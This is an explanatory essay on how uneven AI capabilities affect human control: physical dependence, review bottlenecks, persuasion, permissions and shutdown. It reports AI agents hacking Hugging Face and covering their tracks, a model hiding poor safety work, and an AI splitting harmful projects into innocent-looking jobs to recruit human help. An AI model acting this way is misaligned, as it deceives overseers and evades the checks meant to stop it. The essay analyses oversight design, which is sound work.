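If AI surpasses people at thinking long before it does at physical work, people will still run the power stations, make the chips and repair the machines that AI runs on. They could cut the power to a data center without understanding what the AI inside it was doing. Adding computing power would require builders and electricians, and a chip factory takes years to build even if an AI can design one quickly.

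AI's dependence on people for physical work therefore does a good job of limiting how fast its power can grow. It protects much less well against particular harmful acts, because many of them require no physical work. In July 2026, for example, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

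An AI can hire people to do physical work. A contractor who installs servers sees a work order and a payment, and often can't tell who placed the order or what the servers are for. AI is already fairly good at dealing with workers, judging by the experiments with AI recruiters and managers.

A simple model shows when people's freedom to refuse would protect them. Suppose an AI asks one person after another to do a job. Each person accepts with probability a, or reports the request to someone who puts a stop to it with probability q. Otherwise, the AI asks the next person. The chance that it finds help before anyone reports it is:

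a / (a + q)

| Request (invented figures) | Accept | Report | AI finds help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously criminal | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Suspicious | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Looks like ordinary work | 50% | 1% | 98% |

Refusing to help an AI does little by itself, because the AI can keep asking other people. If nobody reported its requests, it would eventually find help even if only one person in a thousand accepted. Reporting works much better, but people report only what they recognize as wrong, and an AI that plans better than they do can divide a harmful project into jobs that look harmless.

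Cutting the power also becomes harder once people rely on the AI. A hospital that uses it to schedule surgery can't switch it off without delaying operations. If copies run in several countries, people in each country have to shut them down.

Robots will also end this dependence in some places before others. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner points out that automated laboratories can already do some kinds of materials research, in which a machine mixes powders or liquids and measures the result. Laboratories where scientists build and adjust their own equipment will probably need people for much longer.

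A sensible precaution would be to require a named person to be responsible for every work order at data centers, chip factories and high-risk laboratories, so that workers have someone to question. An AI could still deceive or bribe these people, but it would have to do so at every site.

### Persuasion before sound judgment

Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that is very persuasive but often gets facts wrong. They also warn that people who see a system's most impressive abilities may overestimate its weakest ones. Someone who decides whether to approve a plan by discussing it with such a model could easily approve a bad one, especially since Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

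People could lose influence this way without losing their positions. Toner expects that many people in power may stay there but rely increasingly on AI advisers, which could change the kinds of decisions they make. Forethought describes a possible future in which people routinely use AI to find information, make decisions and coordinate before it can do very large tasks independently. AI used this way could help people avoid serious mistakes or mislead them on an enormous scale.

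The checks that still work are those an AI can't get past by persuasion. A proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof's author is. A spending limit also holds when an AI argues well for raising it, provided that the person who sets the limit isn't the one talking to the AI.

An organization could look for this problem by giving AI advice to a random half of its managers and comparing the two groups a year later. If the advised managers were more confident but no more successful, the AI would be better at persuading than at judging. AI's success at forecasting suggests that its judgment isn't far behind its persuasion on questions whose answers eventually become known. The danger is greater for decisions like the hospital director's, where nobody ever learns how the alternative would have turned out.

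### AI research before the evaluation of AI

AI can speed up AI research without having good research ideas. Morris and colleagues point out that engineering work slows much of this research, so an AI that is excellent at coding could remove a large obstacle. An AI that schedules experiments and allocates computing power well could also get more research out of the same hardware.

Testing may not speed up as much as AI development. If AI cut the time between new models from six months to two, but thorough testing still took three, each new model would come out before testers had finished with the last one. They would fall further behind with every release unless they skipped models or tested several at once.

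There are already hints that AI will get good at building AI systems before it gets good at testing them. OpenAI has an automated research intern, but when AI designed evaluations for METR, METR judged none of them useful. GPT-6 Astra also did poor work on some safety research without disclosing it, which is another reason not to assume that AI will help with testing as much as with building.

A company can still refuse to release a model, and a government can still restrict computing power, even if AI is better than people at research. But they would be deciding with little reliable information, and a company that waited for tests could lose customers to one that didn't.

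Toner argues that people should work hard now on using AI for safety research and for defenses against cyberattacks and biological threats, rather than wait for better AI to do it, because the abilities this work requires could be among those that lag. Forethought considers this preparation especially important if AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly speeds up AI research, because institutions would have changed little by then.

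### Everything at about the same time

Morris and colleagues suggest that an AI with very even abilities might have little effect on jobs until it became cheaper than human workers, and then replace them all at once. Human control could change just as abruptly. People would be needed for almost everything until shortly before AI could do without them almost entirely, so they would have little time to notice which kinds of oversight had stopped working.

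Workers would also lose the power to slow things down by refusing to take part. Any legal right to stop a system, and any equipment for doing so, would have to exist before the crossover.

One advantage of even progress is that it is easier to extrapolate. If the weakest abilities were improving quickly in every field, good measurements might give a few years' warning. A fall in the jaggedness index, J, wouldn't be enough to show that progress was becoming more even, because clipping can hide growing gaps.

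### Influencing the order

Forethought argues that people can influence the order by speeding up useful technologies, such as tools for coordination, relative to more dangerous ones. A company can also deliberately leave gaps in its systems' abilities. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* proposes very advanced systems that tend to specialize in particular problems and don't have much autonomy. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company will put human control ahead of maximum capability.

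Unevenness is limited as a safety feature because the gaps belong to individual systems, and customers can combine systems. On a simulated robot benchmark, for example, GPT-6 Astra and π0.5 did much better together than either did alone. A specialist that can plan but not act might no longer be limited to planning as soon as somebody connects it to a system that can act. Deliberate gaps therefore work as a safety measure only if someone also controls what the system can connect to.

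### Is a bottleneck a safeguard?

When AI speeds up part of a process, the slowest remaining part limits how fast the whole process can go. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this with data on more than 100,000 software developers. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

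| Output | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work at later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither is a good replacement for the other.

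With that elasticity, a simplified process with one AI stage and one human stage of equal importance produces:

Y = [½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³]^(−1/3)

Here X is the output of the AI stage, H is the capacity of the human stage, and both start at 1.

| AI stage (X) | Total output, human stage unchanged | Total output, human stage doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 2.8 | 1.24 | 2.27 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | 2.52 |

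The middle column shows why a bottleneck can act as a safeguard. Even unlimited AI output raises the total by only 26% if people still have to do their part at their usual speed. The last column shows that doubling the capacity of the human stage would have raised output by 21% before AI. Once AI has raised X to 2.8, the same doubling would raise output by 83%, so a company has a much stronger reason to hire more reviewers, rush the ones it has or replace them with AI.

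Companies may well choose to replace them. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers were covering more changes than human reviewers within months. Demirer and colleagues expect the constraint to loosen if AI writes code that needs less review or takes over more of the later stages. Their data can't show whether that would be safe, because they measured software quality only indirectly.

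The study also doesn't prove that human review caused the gap. It estimated the elasticity from how the gains shrank at each stage, but they might also have shrunk because much of the extra code wasn't worth releasing. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces it examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. Lack of customer interest is also a bottleneck, but it doesn't give anyone control over AI.

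A bottleneck protects people only if someone at that point can say no and has a reason to. Reviewers who answer to a manager with a release target will probably find it harder to say no as the benefits of speed grow. An outside inspector who gains nothing from faster releases is better able to refuse, though a government that wants economic growth can pressure inspectors too.

### Aims, permissions and stopping

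Some kinds of control don't require people to outperform the AI. A patient can decide which surgical risks are worth taking without knowing how to operate, and a company's owners can close a factory they couldn't run. In the same way, people could set an AI system's aims, decide what it may do, and stop it.

Setting aims takes knowledge of what people want, which AI doesn't automatically have. But an aim almost always leaves something out. An AI told to cut a hospital's waiting times might discourage difficult patients from joining the list, and the managers would have to notice that waiting times had fallen in a way they didn't want. A persuasive AI adviser could also change what the managers want before they set an aim.

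People need less insight into an AI's reasoning to grant it permissions, because they can ask what the worst use of each permission would be. An agent that can read payroll records but not change them can't give anyone a raise, however clever its plan is. Limits have to cover all the agents together, though, because 700 agents with a limit of $500 a day each could spend $350,000 a day. Permissions also become harder to judge as AI gets better at finding unexpected uses for them.

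Stopping a system is the form of control that takes the least understanding of its work. Someone still has to notice a reason to stop it, have a safe way to do so, and act before the damage is done. An AI that hides its actions makes the reason harder to notice, and a very fast one leaves less time to act.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published on September 14, 2026, is meant to protect these forms of control. BNN Bloomberg reports that it would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand. The models would also have to treat any violation of the code as a failure, even if they completed the task. The draft should guide model development from 2027 onward, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

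Microsoft planned to consult the public for six weeks and then use the code to train its models. Such training can make resistance less likely, but it can't guarantee obedience. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the Hugging Face hack "a warning shot." Whoever is responsible for agents like those also needs to be able to cancel their passwords and shut down the computers they run on, so that stopping them doesn't depend on their willingness to stop.

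A deeper objection is that people with formal authority over an AI they don't understand end up approving its decisions out of habit. Suppose a manager can stop an AI that runs a company's supply chain. The AI has made 1,000 good decisions, many of which looked strange at the time. When it makes another strange decision, the manager knows that stopping the AI will cost money and can't explain why the decision might be wrong. Letting the AI continue is the sensible choice almost every time, and after a few years the manager may stop checking. The code's requirement for understandable communication would help, but an explanation can be easy to understand and still leave out what matters.

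Organizations can keep some control by deciding in advance what happens when nobody understands what an AI system is doing. If the system's permissions expire every month unless a manager renews them, it stops when the manager isn't paying attention. A rule can also automatically stop an agent that contacts an unapproved computer or tries to give itself more access, so that nobody has to win an argument with it first. Regular practice shutdowns would show whether the organization can still operate without the AI.

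These measures can also weaken over time. Managers may renew permissions without reading them, and engineers tired of false alarms may loosen the rules. Someone also has to understand the system well enough to choose the triggers, which gets harder as AI improves. The measures are most useful against dangers that people can describe in advance, such as unauthorized payments or copying, and much less useful against a long series of permitted decisions that gradually leaves people worse off.
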